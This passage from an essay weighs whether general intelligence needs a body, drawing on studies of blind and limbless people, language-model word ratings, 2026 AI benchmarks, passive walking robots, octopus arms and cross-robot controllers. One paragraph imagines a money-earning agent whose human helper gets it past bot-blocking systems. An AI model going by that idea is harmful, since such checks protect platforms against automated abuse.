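Tan and Jaiswal's second claim is about how people will recognise AGI. There is no agreed test, so it will be a matter of judgement. They predict that most discerning AI researchers won't be fully convinced until a system has controlled a robot successfully for a long time in uncontrolled, everyday conditions. They may be right about the researchers, but a system can have an ability before anyone is convinced of it. Their definition of embodiment includes virtual environments, so a simulated body could be enough to build AGI, but it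 would not be enough to demonstrate it.

Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. Efimov and colleagues define AGI as a robot that can pursue goals in both physical and virtual settings, with and without language, so their AGI has a body by definition. Paolo and colleagues instead use "embodied" broadly. They include a network router that learns from the traffic passing through it, and think that social media recommenders are closer to embodiment than language models are, because the recommenders learn continually from users' reactions. By this standard, a program that learned from its own experience on the internet would have the kind of body they are calling for.

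### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan describe such a program to support their claim that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment. They define intelligence by four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They argue that a digital agent can have all four. Prediction needs no grounding, as language models show. The other three need feedback from something outside the agent's symbols, but it doesn't have to be physical.

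Much of the argument's conclusion follows from its definition of intelligence. The definition's four properties were chosen by examining five published definitions, a reasonable method, but none of the four mentions a body or physical skill. In this argument, intelligence also means mastery of one's environment, so an agent that exists in software doesn't need physical intuition. Someone who counts making coffee as part of general intelligence would reject the argument here.

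The definition also sets no minimum level for the four properties. A small program that learns by trial and error to escape from a maze on a screen has a goal, predicts what each move will do, discovers which moves change its position, and improves with practice. By a literal reading it has all four properties, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. Ma and Narayanan could reply that the properties come in degrees, but they would then have to show that a bodiless agent can have them to a human degree. Going through the properties one by one doesn't show that.

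Grounding is also a weak requirement, at least as they use the term. They count human ratings of a model's answers as a source of grounded values, and most chatbots have been trained on such ratings. They also say their argument doesn't depend on whether text alone can ground meaning. If it can, almost any language model meets the requirement, and the claim that intelligence needs grounding rules out very little.

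Their main example is a language model that uses the internet, keeps files as its memory, writes its own tools and has to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It might sell bug fixes or small programs, compare what each earns, and do more of whatever pays best. A cooperative person transfers money for it, completes identity checks and gets it past the systems that block bots, but all the ideas must come from the agent. The agent has the use of someone else's body, so it isn't quite a mind without one. The example does show that one party can do the thinking while another does the tasks that require a body.

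Software is in some ways better than the physical world for learning about cause and effect. A program that crashes gives an immediate, definite result, and an agent can run it again with one line changed and everything else the same, which nobody can do with a conversation or a spilled drink. But people designed software to be orderly, and much of it does nothing until it receives a command. An agent that had worked only with software would have had little practice with things that slip, bend or move before it has finished thinking.

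Ma and Narayanan answer one version of this worry, that digital signals are too coarse to represent the physical world. They cite the sampling theorem, under which a continuous signal can be rebuilt exactly from samples taken at more than twice its highest frequency. People hear up to about 20,000 cycles a second, so a little over 40,000 samples a second are enough for sound. A digital system can therefore record what a microphone picks up. The theorem doesn't help with interaction, because a recording of a falling glass can't show what would have happened if the agent had caught it. To learn that, the agent needs a real glass or a simulator that behaves like one.

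If AGI means matching people only at cognitive tasks, none of the four arguments shows that software and human writing would be insufficient. If it includes physical tasks, the case for a body is much stronger, and Ma and Narayanan accept much of it. They agree that AI will probably become intelligent first in embodied systems, because a consistent simulated world is so hard to build, and that bodily experience "may be the only tractable way" to learn physical intuition. They largely agree with Brooks about the easiest route, though they disagree with him about what is possible.

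## What do unusual bodies and bodiless AI systems show?

If general intelligence required a standard set of senses and limbs, people born without some of them should think less well, and a system with none should hardly think at all. Researchers have tested the first prediction on people born without sight or arms, and a related idea on animals that grew up without normal movement. Language models now provide a test of the second prediction.

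### The kitten carousel

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein published the classic animal experiment on whether an animal has to move itself to learn to use its eyes, or only has to see the right things. They used ten pairs of kittens, most of which had lived in the dark until they were 8 to 12 weeks old. For three hours a day, each pair went into a small round room with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness. The other sat in a basket connected to the harness, so that the basket moved as the first kitten did. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the first could change what it saw by walking.

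After about 30 hours of this, the walking kittens stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, and blinked at approaching objects. They also avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over a drop. The carried kittens did not reliably do any of these things, although their pupils reacted normally to light and their eyes could follow a moving object. They caught up after two days of running freely in a lit room.

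The usual conclusion is that animals need a working sensorimotor loop to learn to guide their movements by sight. Differences in attention could also explain the result, because a kitten in a basket has little reason to notice how far away things are. Richard Walk and colleagues later found that kittens could learn to avoid the cliff without walking if they had moving toy cars to watch. Held and Hein also tested only bodily reactions, so their experiment provides little evidence about abilities that don't require them.

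People who have never walked are a better guide to general intelligence. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, and children with the more severe forms never crawl or walk. In 2002, Alexander von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and teenagers with the disease, including some who could walk, and found normal average intelligence. Most of these children could still talk, use their hands a little and ask someone to move them, so they had much more control than the kittens in the basket.

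### What do blind people know about appearance?

The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow but might believe that "yellow" was a texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested this kind of knowledge in 20 adults who had been blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults. In the main task, participants sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers counted how often each group put any two animals in the same pile, and calculated the correlation between the groups' patterns, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

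The correlation was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. This is surprising if blind people learn about appearance by remembering what others tell them, because sighted people described colour the most consistently. Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but not that its breast is red.

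This kind of inference misses some details. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted participants both knew that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants ranked bears as larger than cows.

Even for colour, blind people know more than Locke expected. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) compared about 20 blind and 20 sighted people. The blind participants agreed less about the colours of particular objects. But when asked how likely two examples of the same thing were to have the same colour, both groups gave high ratings for natural things such as lemons and for stop signs, whose colour serves a purpose, and low ratings for cars. They followed the same pattern with invented objects, which nobody could have described to them. So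 the blind participants had a working theory of how objects get their colours, despite never having seen colour.

Some associations with colour seem to be weaker without sight. Sighted people tend to think of red as heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age made the same association, but less strongly.

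### Recognising arm movements without arms

According to one influential theory, we recognise what other people are doing by unconsciously imitating it in the parts of the brain that control our own movements. People born without arms cannot do this for arm movements, so the theory predicts that they will recognise those movements more slowly or less accurately.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested five such people. The participants watched an actress mime 20 actions, such as playing the guitar. Each clip started at a third of a second and got longer until the participant could name the action. All five did as well as people with arms. In a harder test, the participants saw only 12 moving dots at an actor's main joints. Three of the five had particular trouble with arm actions. The other two did not, which the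 researchers took as proof that vision alone could be enough.

They revised this conclusion after testing three more people. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023), the people without arms again recognised mimed actions normally. When actions were shown as dots, however, the typical participant with legs but no arms recognised 10 of 20 arm actions and 18 of 20 other actions, while the typical person with arms recognised 14 arm actions and 17 others. A woman born without arms or legs did worse than people with limbs on both kinds of action. Both groups recognised nearly all of the same arm actions in ordinary videos.

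So having arms doesn't seem necessary for recognising what arms do, but it helps when the picture is poor. Vannuscorps and Caramazza compare this with lip-reading, which helps people follow speech in a noisy room but isn't needed in a quiet one.

The sample was only eight people, and they varied a lot. One had working hands attached just below her shoulders, so she had some experience of using hands. The participants might also have developed unusually good vision to compensate, though the researchers know of no evidence for this. Results from other groups are also mixed. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people whose faces have been paralysed since birth read expressions as well as anyone. But in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) asked people whether pictures showed left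 or right hands, and those born without a hand made more mistakes than amputees or people with two hands.

The moving-dot result gives some support to the researchers who treat AI's trouble with dot figures as a sign that it lacks bodily experience, because experience of a limb seems to help people make sense of the dots. But people born without arms still recognised about half of the arm actions, so experience of a limb can't be the only way to recognise its movements.

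### Learning language by touch

Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months, yet she became an author and gave lectures around the world. Her case shows that a person can master a language almost entirely by touch, though she may have picked up a few words before the illness.

In 1986 the linguist Carol Chomsky published a more systematic study of three deafblind adults, two of whom had lost their sight and hearing as toddlers. They had learned English through Tadoma, a method of resting a hand on a speaker's face and neck to feel the movements of the lips, jaw and throat. Chomsky found that their English differed only slightly from that of other adults.

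There are fewer successful cases among people who were deafblind from birth. The best known is Marie Heurtin, a French girl who could hardly communicate when she arrived at a convent school in 1895, aged ten. A nun took away a small knife that Heurtin loved, and gave it back when Heurtin made a sign for it. She went on to learn sign language and Braille. Many children born deafblind never get this far, but they often have other disabilities from the same cause, and few get such intensive teaching, so it is hard to tell how much the missing early experience matters.

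These cases are good evidence that no single sense or limb is essential for human intelligence. They don't show that people could do without all of them at once, because everyone in these studies relied on what they still had. Blind people can learn an object's shape by touch, deafblind people can use their hands, and people without arms can watch others use theirs. They also all inherited brains that evolved in animals with bodies. Testing whether intelligence needs a body at all would require a system that has never had one.

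### Do language models understand words as people do?

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 to guess how many colours various objects have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Having many colours was useful for only one object in each pair.

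The blind people, the sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects that benefited from them. The average correlation with the sighted group's answers was 0.72 for other sighted people, 0.59 for blind people and about 0.5 for GPT-4. On the difference within each pair, GPT-4 matched the blind participants fairly well (0.60) but the sighted participants poorly (0.23). That would make sense if GPT-4 and blind people both rely on language, but with only 30 pairs, the gap between the two figures could easily be chance.

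The largest comparison, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), covers far more than colour. The researchers asked four models from 2023 to rate thousands of English words on 18 scales. Human volunteers had already rated the same words in earlier surveys. Seven scales covered general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body.

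At first, the models replied that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers changed the question to how much "human beings" experience each thing. The study therefore measures how well a model can predict people's reports about their bodies.

To compare a model with people, the researchers ranked the words by each set of ratings and calculated the Spearman correlation. If there are no ties, it is

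ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. Suppose people rank five words for smell in the order coffee, rose, soap, table, justice, and a model swaps the first two. Two words are then off by one place each, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. If the model had put all five in the opposite order, it would be −1.

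People also disagree with each other, so a model shouldn't have to match everyone perfectly. Xu and colleagues therefore checked whether each model was less similar to individual people than those people were to each other. The table shows how often they found no evidence that the model was less similar.

| Type of scale | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General qualities | 16 of 28 comparisons | 7 of 7 |
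| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

All the models did best on general qualities, and only GPT-4 ever reached the human standard on the senses or movement. The decline from general qualities to the senses and movement isn't completely regular. GPT-4's correlation with people's average ratings was 0.64 for how exciting a word is, a general quality, but 0.66 for the hands and arms and 0.76 for touch.

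Comparing ratings one scale at a time can miss how words relate to each other. Pasta and roses both smell, for example, but pasta is much more like noodles than roses. Xu and colleagues therefore treated each word's ratings as coordinates, measured the distance between every pair of words, and compared the models' distances with people's. All four models matched people less well on the senses than on general qualities. The two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, did even worse on movement, but Google's PaLM and Gemini did about as badly on movement as on the senses.

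Xu and colleagues suggest that movement is especially hard either because people write less about it or because understanding it depends more on having done it. If the problem is too little writing, developers could record more movement, but more recordings might not help if understanding movement depends on doing it.

### Does training on images help?

Xu and colleagues also compared models that had probably learned from images with earlier models that had learned only from text. For each scale, they looked at how much closer GPT-4 was to people than GPT-3.5 was, and how much closer Gemini was than PaLM. The newer models improved most on scales closely related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement for the OpenAI models and about 26% for the Google models. The models also improved on touch, perhaps because we can often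 see what something would feel like.

This is suggestive, but there are only two pairs of models, and the newer model in each pair differed from the older one in more than its training on images. It is also unclear which models were trained on images. Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 as trained on both text and images, while Hauptman and colleagues describe a version from the same period as trained only on text. Xu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on text, performed about as well as GPT-4. Some of GPT-4's improvement may therefore have come from being a better model overall. A fairer experiment would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on images.

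More recent evidence suggests that results also depend on how researchers question the models. When asked to rate how strongly a word relates to the body and the senses, larger models come closer to people's ratings. But when models list the properties they associate with a word, they don't draw on bodily experience in the way people do. They seem to have learned this information but to use it less readily than people do.

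Qiu (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language alone. As evidence, Qiu reports that language models' representations predict people's judgements and match patterns of activity in the human brain. These findings are compatible with Xu and colleagues' results, because a model could organise concepts much as people do overall and still misrepresent how a rose smells or how it feels to kick a ball.

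It is also unclear how much this matters for AGI. Rating every smell exactly as people do might not make a system useful in a kitchen, and a system that rated smells badly might still be an excellent engineer. If AGI is defined by what a system can do, problem-solving tests are more informative than smell ratings.

### Physical and spatial reasoning

Text contains a surprising amount of information about space. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave place names to Llama 2, a model trained on text, and recorded its internal activity. They could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from that activity with a linear formula, even for places they hadn't used to fit the formula. Llama 2 had never been shown a map, but its training text included many sentences about which towns are near each other.

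Working out the layout of a room is harder. In *Thinking in Space*, Jihan Yang and colleagues (2024) showed video-capable models footage of indoor spaces and asked questions about properties such as distances, directions and routes. People got about 79% on a sample of the questions, and the best model got about 45% on the full set. Telling the models to reason step by step in words didn't help, but they judged distances better when they first drew a rough map of the room. These scores show which abilities came late, but they don't measure what AI can do in 2026, because much stronger models have appeared since.

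### What can systems without bodies do in 2026?

Some of the hardest mathematics tests are now too easy for the leading AI systems. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

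The testing organisation METR measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Success on well-defined tasks doesn't always carry over to open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents investigate questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

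Interactive puzzles are the most relevant to the argument about bodies, because the player has to learn by acting. In ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, the player gets no instructions for a series of small game worlds and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve them all. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%.

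GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores in September. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and sends the model's moves back. On ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra scored 62.7%. On a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view over a long game, it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize uses the lower figure to compare models, since a company's own tools could give its model an advantage. For the question of whether a system needs a body, the higher figure is fair evidence too, because better note-keeping isn't a body. (ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.)

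These results show that a system doesn't need a body to do advanced mathematics or learn the rules of an unfamiliar game. They don't show that a system can do without a sensorimotor loop, because ARC-AGI-3 provides one in software. The player makes a move, sees what changes, and tries something else. But the game worlds, like most software, are much more orderly than physical environments such as a kitchen.

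### Borrowed experience

The best objection to this evidence is that these systems aren't independent of bodies, because they learn from people who have them. Gallego, one of the neuroscientists interviewed by the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, said that large models excel "because they were literally trained on us". In Hauptman and colleagues' experiment, for example, GPT-4 was asked to explain its guess about the colours of an instruction manual and replied, "Most I've seen usually have a base color". It had never seen a manual, but it had learned from the writing of many people who had.

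The objection is partly right. As Tan and Jaiswal argued about ripe bananas, somebody had to have the experience first, and even the photographs in an image collection mostly needed someone to take them. The objection also fits the pattern Xu and colleagues found. If models get their knowledge of bodies from human writing, they should know least about what people seldom write down, which probably includes movement. Even Ma and Narayanan base their imagined agent on language because it is the most plentiful record of what people perceive and believe.

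But knowledge that depends on other people's experience can still be real, as when blind people learn about colour from the sighted. A model trained on text differs from them in degree. It gets everything second-hand, while a blind person can relate what they hear about an object to what they know from touch and sound.

Some abilities also depend very little on human experience. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It was given the rules but no records of human games. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier. Go is a small, closed domain, so this doesn't show that a system could develop general intelligence in the same way.

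Mathematics is a broader example. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer program can check, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. The model learned mathematics from human writing, and the linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez have argued that even mathematical ideas began with bodily experiences such as collecting objects and walking along a path. Even if they are right, a new proof goes beyond what people had already learned through bodily experience, and a program can check it without having any such experience.

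Researchers could test the objection more directly by training one model on ordinary text and another on text without any descriptions of touch and movement, then comparing how well the two solve physical and mathematical problems. If the second model did much worse on the physical problems but just as well on the mathematical ones, that would show which abilities depend on people's descriptions of bodily experience. The filtering would be difficult because bodily experience affects so much of language, including phrases like "grasping an idea".

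Even the strongest form of the objection allows for a system without a body. For an engineer, it constrains where the training data comes from, and people have already met that constraint for anything they have written down or photographed. Machines can also copy that record any number of times, so each new system doesn't need new bodies to produce its data.

The objection still matters for knowledge that nobody has recorded. People rarely describe how hard to squeeze a ripe tomato, and their descriptions are too vague to control a hand. Someone or something has to pick up many tomatoes to find out, but an AI system could learn from recordings of a person wearing a sensor glove, or of a robot in another building, without ever touching a tomato itself.

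## Does the shape of a body do part of the work of a mind?

Soft fingertips make it easier to pick up a ripe tomato. They flatten against the skin and spread the force, so a grip that is slightly too hard does no damage. A hand with bare steel fingers would need better sensors and faster corrections to do as well. This is an example of *morphological computation*, in which a body's shape and materials do work that a controller would otherwise have to do.

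The roboticist Cecilia Laschi builds soft machines inspired by the octopus. In New Atlas' *Will AI need a body to come close to human-like intelligence?*, she says that the human knee gives a little on uneven ground, so people compensate "mechanically, without using the brain". That is slightly too strong, because the nervous system also adjusts the leg muscles during walking, but some machines do walk by mechanics alone.

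### Walking without a controller

*Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes a two-legged machine that walks down a gentle slope with nothing controlling its gait. It moves like a wagon wheel without a rim, rolling on the ends of its spokes. Each time a spoke hits the ground, the wheel loses a fixed fraction of its speed. On level ground it soon stops, but on a slope gravity adds the same amount of energy at every step.

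Let s be the square of the wheel's speed just after a spoke lands, since energy depends on the square of speed. Let G be the amount that the slope adds to s during one step, and η the fraction of the speed that survives each landing. After the next landing, the new value of s is

η²(s + G)

If η is 0.9 and G is 1, the wheel keeps a steady pace when s is 0.81/0.19, or about 4.3. If it starts too fast, with s at 8, s falls to 7.3 after one step, and if it starts too slowly, with s at 2, s rises to 2.4. The fast wheel loses more energy at each landing than the slope adds, and the slow one loses less. Either way, the gap between s and its steady value shrinks by 19% with each step, without a sensor to measure the speed or a program to correct it.

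McGeer's walker replaces the spokes with two legs on curved feet. While one leg rolls forward over its foot, the other swings from the hip like a pendulum and arrives in time to take the weight. In an idealised version, a step of any length takes about 65% of the time of one full pendulum swing, so the leg's length and weight distribution set the rhythm. The real machine took about 0.63 seconds a step and walked at 0.46 metres a second down a 2.5% slope. McGeer calculated that about 70% of a small error in speed would remain after each step, which leaves less than 3% after ten steps.

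The machine's legs were stiff, so small motors had to lift each foot to stop it from hitting the ground as it swung. The motors did not drive the walking, but they wasted about 3 joules a step, 15 times the energy used by the walking itself. McGeer calculated that freely swinging knees could do this job instead, and Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) later built a gravity-powered walker with knees. It weighed 4.8 kilograms and walked at about 0.51 metres a second down a 3.1-degree slope. It used 1.3 watts, which matches the power gravity supplies to that weight moving at that speed down that slope.

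Some other two-legged robots of the 1980s used a controller to command their joint angles throughout each step. A passive walker does not need that calculation. McGeer planned a powered version whose controller would check the machine's state only once per step, whereas robot controllers today often issue new commands hundreds of times a second.

The controller still has to do everything else. A passive walker can't choose a route, turn a corner or climb stairs, and McGeer expected that sideways balance would need active control. He calculated that a typical walker could survive a push while walking about a quarter as strong as the one needed to topple it when standing with its legs locked. The design also has to be precise. A little friction in the hip can stop the machine from walking, and shifting the legs' centre of mass by a few millimetres made a noticeable difference when McGeer started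 it by hand. The designer therefore takes over part of the controller's computation by finding the right shape and weight for the legs, as natural selection does in animals.

### What an octopus arm can do by itself

An octopus arm has no bones and can bend anywhere along its length, in any direction. If the brain had to set the position of every part, it would have a huge number of variables to control. Levy and Hochner (2017), in *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion*, explain that when an octopus reaches for something, a wave of stiffening muscle travels along the arm and pushes a bend ahead of it towards the tip. So the brain needs to control only three or four quantities: two for the direction of the arm's base, one for the wave and perhaps one for how far the arm stretches.

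Sumbre, Gutfreund and colleagues (2001), in *Control of octopus arm extension by a peripheral motor program*, tested whether an octopus arm can extend without the brain. They cut the connection between the arm and the brain, then stimulated the arm electrically or mechanically. It extended almost as it does in an intact animal. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* reports that separated arms can also probe, grip with their suckers and pull away from something harmful. It suggests that the brain chooses the general behaviour and circuits in the arm determine the details.

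An octopus brings food to its mouth by bending its arm at a temporary elbow. One wave of muscle activity starts where the suckers hold the food and travels towards the body. Another starts at the base of the arm and travels outwards, and the elbow forms where they meet. If the food is 30 centimetres from the base and both waves travel at the same speed, they meet after 15 centimetres, so the elbow divides that part of the arm into two equal segments.

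Equal segments let the arm bring food all the way back to its base, and the mouth is in the middle of the ring of arms. If the segments were unequal, folding the elbow could bring the food no closer to the base than the difference between their lengths, so segments of 10 and 20 centimetres would leave it 10 centimetres short. If the distance to the food changes to 40 centimetres, the waves meet at 20 centimetres, and the brain doesn't have to work out a new position for the elbow.

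Crawling is simple for a similar reason. Each arm pushes the body in one fixed direction, and all the arms push about equally hard. If two neighbouring arms push together, the body moves halfway between their two directions. To steer, the octopus only has to choose which arms push. Levy and Hochner found no sign of the regular rhythm that drives walking in insects.

Neurons in an octopus's arms, rather than the arms' shape, do most of the work that the arms take over from the brain. A detached arm still contains a large part of the animal's nervous system. *In vivo electrophysiology recordings and computational modeling can predict octopus arm movement* describes recordings from one such arm, in which the number of nerve pulses in the first tenth of a second after stimulation helped to predict how the arm would move. The arm's muscles and geometry matter too, because the waves find the midpoint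 by travelling along the arm, but a program given the food's location could calculate the midpoint by dividing by two.

The octopus is therefore better evidence for spreading computation around a body than for replacing it with mechanics. Its brain has less to calculate and less to send through the relatively few nerve fibres that connect it to the arms, but it still has to choose a target and use sight and touch to adjust the movement. Engineers can copy this arrangement by giving each limb its own small processor, or by dividing up the software on a single computer. In vertebrates, circuits in the spinal cord can similarly produce reflexes and the rhythm of walking with little help from the brain.

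### Bodies that make learning faster

A good body might also make it easier to learn new skills. *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (Gupta, Savarese and colleagues, 2021) tested this by evolving virtual animals. Each had a round head and up to ten limbs, and the rules allowed about 10¹⁸ designs. The researchers began with 576 random bodies. Each was controlled by a neural network that started with no skills and learned by trial and error over 5 million interactions with its surroundings.

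The computer then repeatedly picked four bodies at random and copied the one that had learned to perform best. Each copy had a small change, such as an extra limb or a different joint, and replaced the oldest body in the population. The copy started with an untrained network, so it inherited none of its parent's learned skills. Each experiment trained about 4,000 bodies over roughly ten generations.

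Some populations evolved on flat ground. Others had to cross hills, steps and rubble, and a third group had to push a box to a target over the same rough terrain. Many of the bodies that evolved on flat ground moved by falling forwards and catching themselves, while those that pushed boxes developed arms like pincers.

Gupta and colleagues took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained new networks to control them on eight new tasks, including patrolling, climbing a slope and moving a ball. Bodies from the box-pushing environment did better than bodies from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. When the networks had only a fifth as much time to learn, those bodies did better on all eight, and by a larger margin. Because every network started from scratch, the difference must have come from the bodies.

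Learning also got faster as the bodies evolved. Within ten generations, the average time a network needed to reach a fixed standard fell by half, even though the computer selected bodies only for their performance at the end of training. Gupta and colleagues call this a morphological Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in the 1890s that evolution could gradually turn learned behaviour into instinct. They think the faster learners had more stable bodies that wasted less energy. Energy efficiency was correlated with faster learning and better final performance, but some other property of the bodies could explain the correlation.

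### Is this about intelligence or only movement?

Gupta and colleagues use the term "morphological intelligence" for a body's ability to make new tasks easier to learn. All eight of their tasks involve movement, so the experiment provides no evidence that a well-shaped body would help a system learn algebra or plan a budget.

The shape of a body could also help the mind indirectly. Gupta and colleagues mention a conjecture that when evolution makes basic skills easier to learn, an animal has more learning capacity left for skills such as imitation and language. This is plausible for an animal whose brain can't grow much, but less persuasive for a machine, because its owner can add processors. The children with spinal muscular atrophy who never walked had normal intelligence, which also suggests that reasoning doesn't depend much on a body that moves well.

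A New Atlas article suggests that machines may need soft, adaptable bodies to reach AGI. It describes materials that regulate their own movement, including a gel made by Ximin He's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. The gel changes shape in response to a stimulus, and the new shape alters how much of the stimulus it receives, the same kind of feedback a thermostat uses. Such materials could make robots cheaper and easier to control, but the article gives no example of one helping with a problem that doesn't involve sensing or movement.

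If AGI has to perform physical tasks, a well-designed body is a practical advantage because it leaves less for the controller to do. It is probably not a strict requirement, since a fast enough controller with good enough sensors could make up for many faults in the body.

### Does a controller work in only one body?

A controller that relies on one body's shape might do badly in another. Kawato (2008), in *From ‘Understanding the Brain by Creating the Brain’ towards manipulative neuroscience*, wrote that a theory of control that is optimal for one type of body "may not be optimal" for others. A theory that is not optimal could still work. He was explaining why a robot for testing theories of the human brain should have a body like ours, and he made an exception for robots built for engineering purposes.

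Kawato's theory of the cerebellum shows how a controller can depend on its body and still adapt to a new one. He proposes that the cerebellum learns an internal model that turns a desired movement into the commands that will produce it. At first the model is poor, and a cruder system corrects the arm when it strays. The cerebellum uses each correction as an error signal and changes the model until few corrections are needed. The resulting model fits one arm, but the same learning process would work for a longer or heavier one.

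Engineers have tried to go further by training one controller for many robots. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes images and instructions and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on pictures and text, then train it on recordings of robots at work, often with a person steering. For each moment in a recording, the network receives the camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate", and learns to predict what the robot did next.

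Robots with different joints need different commands, so the recordings have to share a format. A common format describes only the movement of the gripper, with three numbers for its change in position, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens. Software on each robot then calculates how the joints must move. This format suits many kinds of arm, but it can't describe the movement of each finger of a hand.

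*Open X-Embodiment* (2023) made this approach popular. In the project, 21 institutions pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. Google DeepMind, which took part, reported that training on the shared data made one of its robots about three times as successful at skills that appeared only in other robots' recordings. In 2025 it reported that a newer model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, could transfer skills from a two-armed tabletop robot to a humanoid. In both cases the training data included recordings from the robot that received the skill, so the results show that skills can transfer between robots, but not that a model can control a body that was absent from its training data.

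### How well do skills transfer to new bodies?

*LAP* (Zha, 2026) reports that even models trained on many robots are closely tied to those robots and typically need expensive extra training to work on a new one. Zha's model describes movements in ordinary language, which the underlying network already handles well. On robots it had not been trained on, it succeeded more than 50% of the time on average, about twice as often as the best earlier models.

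*RDT2* (2026) describes a model that learned from recordings of people and from captioned images, with no robot data. It then controlled unfamiliar robots in simple tasks, such as picking up a named object or wiping a table, with new objects in new places. The paper reports that the success rate "is not high", but the result is still evidence that a machine can learn something about handling objects from human bodies.

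*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes another approach, a model that predicts future video as well as movements, so it can learn from video that doesn't include movement commands. After 10 to 20 minutes of video from a different robot, the model's average progress on unfamiliar tasks rose from 38.3% to 55.4%. Video of people raised it to 54.3%, though with a standard error of about 10 points. These figures measure how far the robot got through a task, not how often it finished. The two robots were fairly similar, both with two arms and the same basic kind of gripper.

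*SkelWAM* (September 2026) reports a harder test with ten unfamiliar bodies. Its model succeeded in 43.3% of 1,000 attempts, compared with 7.1% for the best competing method. The model's success rate was about 61% in the two easier groups of tasks, but only 15% in the group with different goals and 18% in the group of longer tasks.

How unusual a body looked did not reliably predict how well the model could control it. Its scores on seven-joint arms ranged from 19% to 62%. It scored 59% on the one continuum robot, which bends along its length somewhat like an octopus arm, but only 13% on the UR5e, an ordinary industrial arm. These results fit Kawato's cautious wording. A controller can often work in a body it didn't train on, but it usually works less well, and developers can't yet rely on it.

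### Moravec's paradox

Picking up a cup is easier for people than multiplying large numbers, but the reverse is true for machines. Lorenz (2026), in *Computers as Brains*, describes this mismatch, known as *Moravec's paradox*, and adds social skills to the things that are easy for people but hard for machines. Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers but could not perceive and move as well as a one-year-old.

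His explanation was evolutionary, like the argument Brooks made a few years later. Perception and movement evolved long before abstract reasoning, so people perceive and move very well without noticing the effort, but are probably not very good at reasoning. On this view, the paradox comes partly from the standard of comparison, because people compare chess programs with human players, whose species evolved without playing chess, but compare robot hands with human hands, which are among the best in nature.

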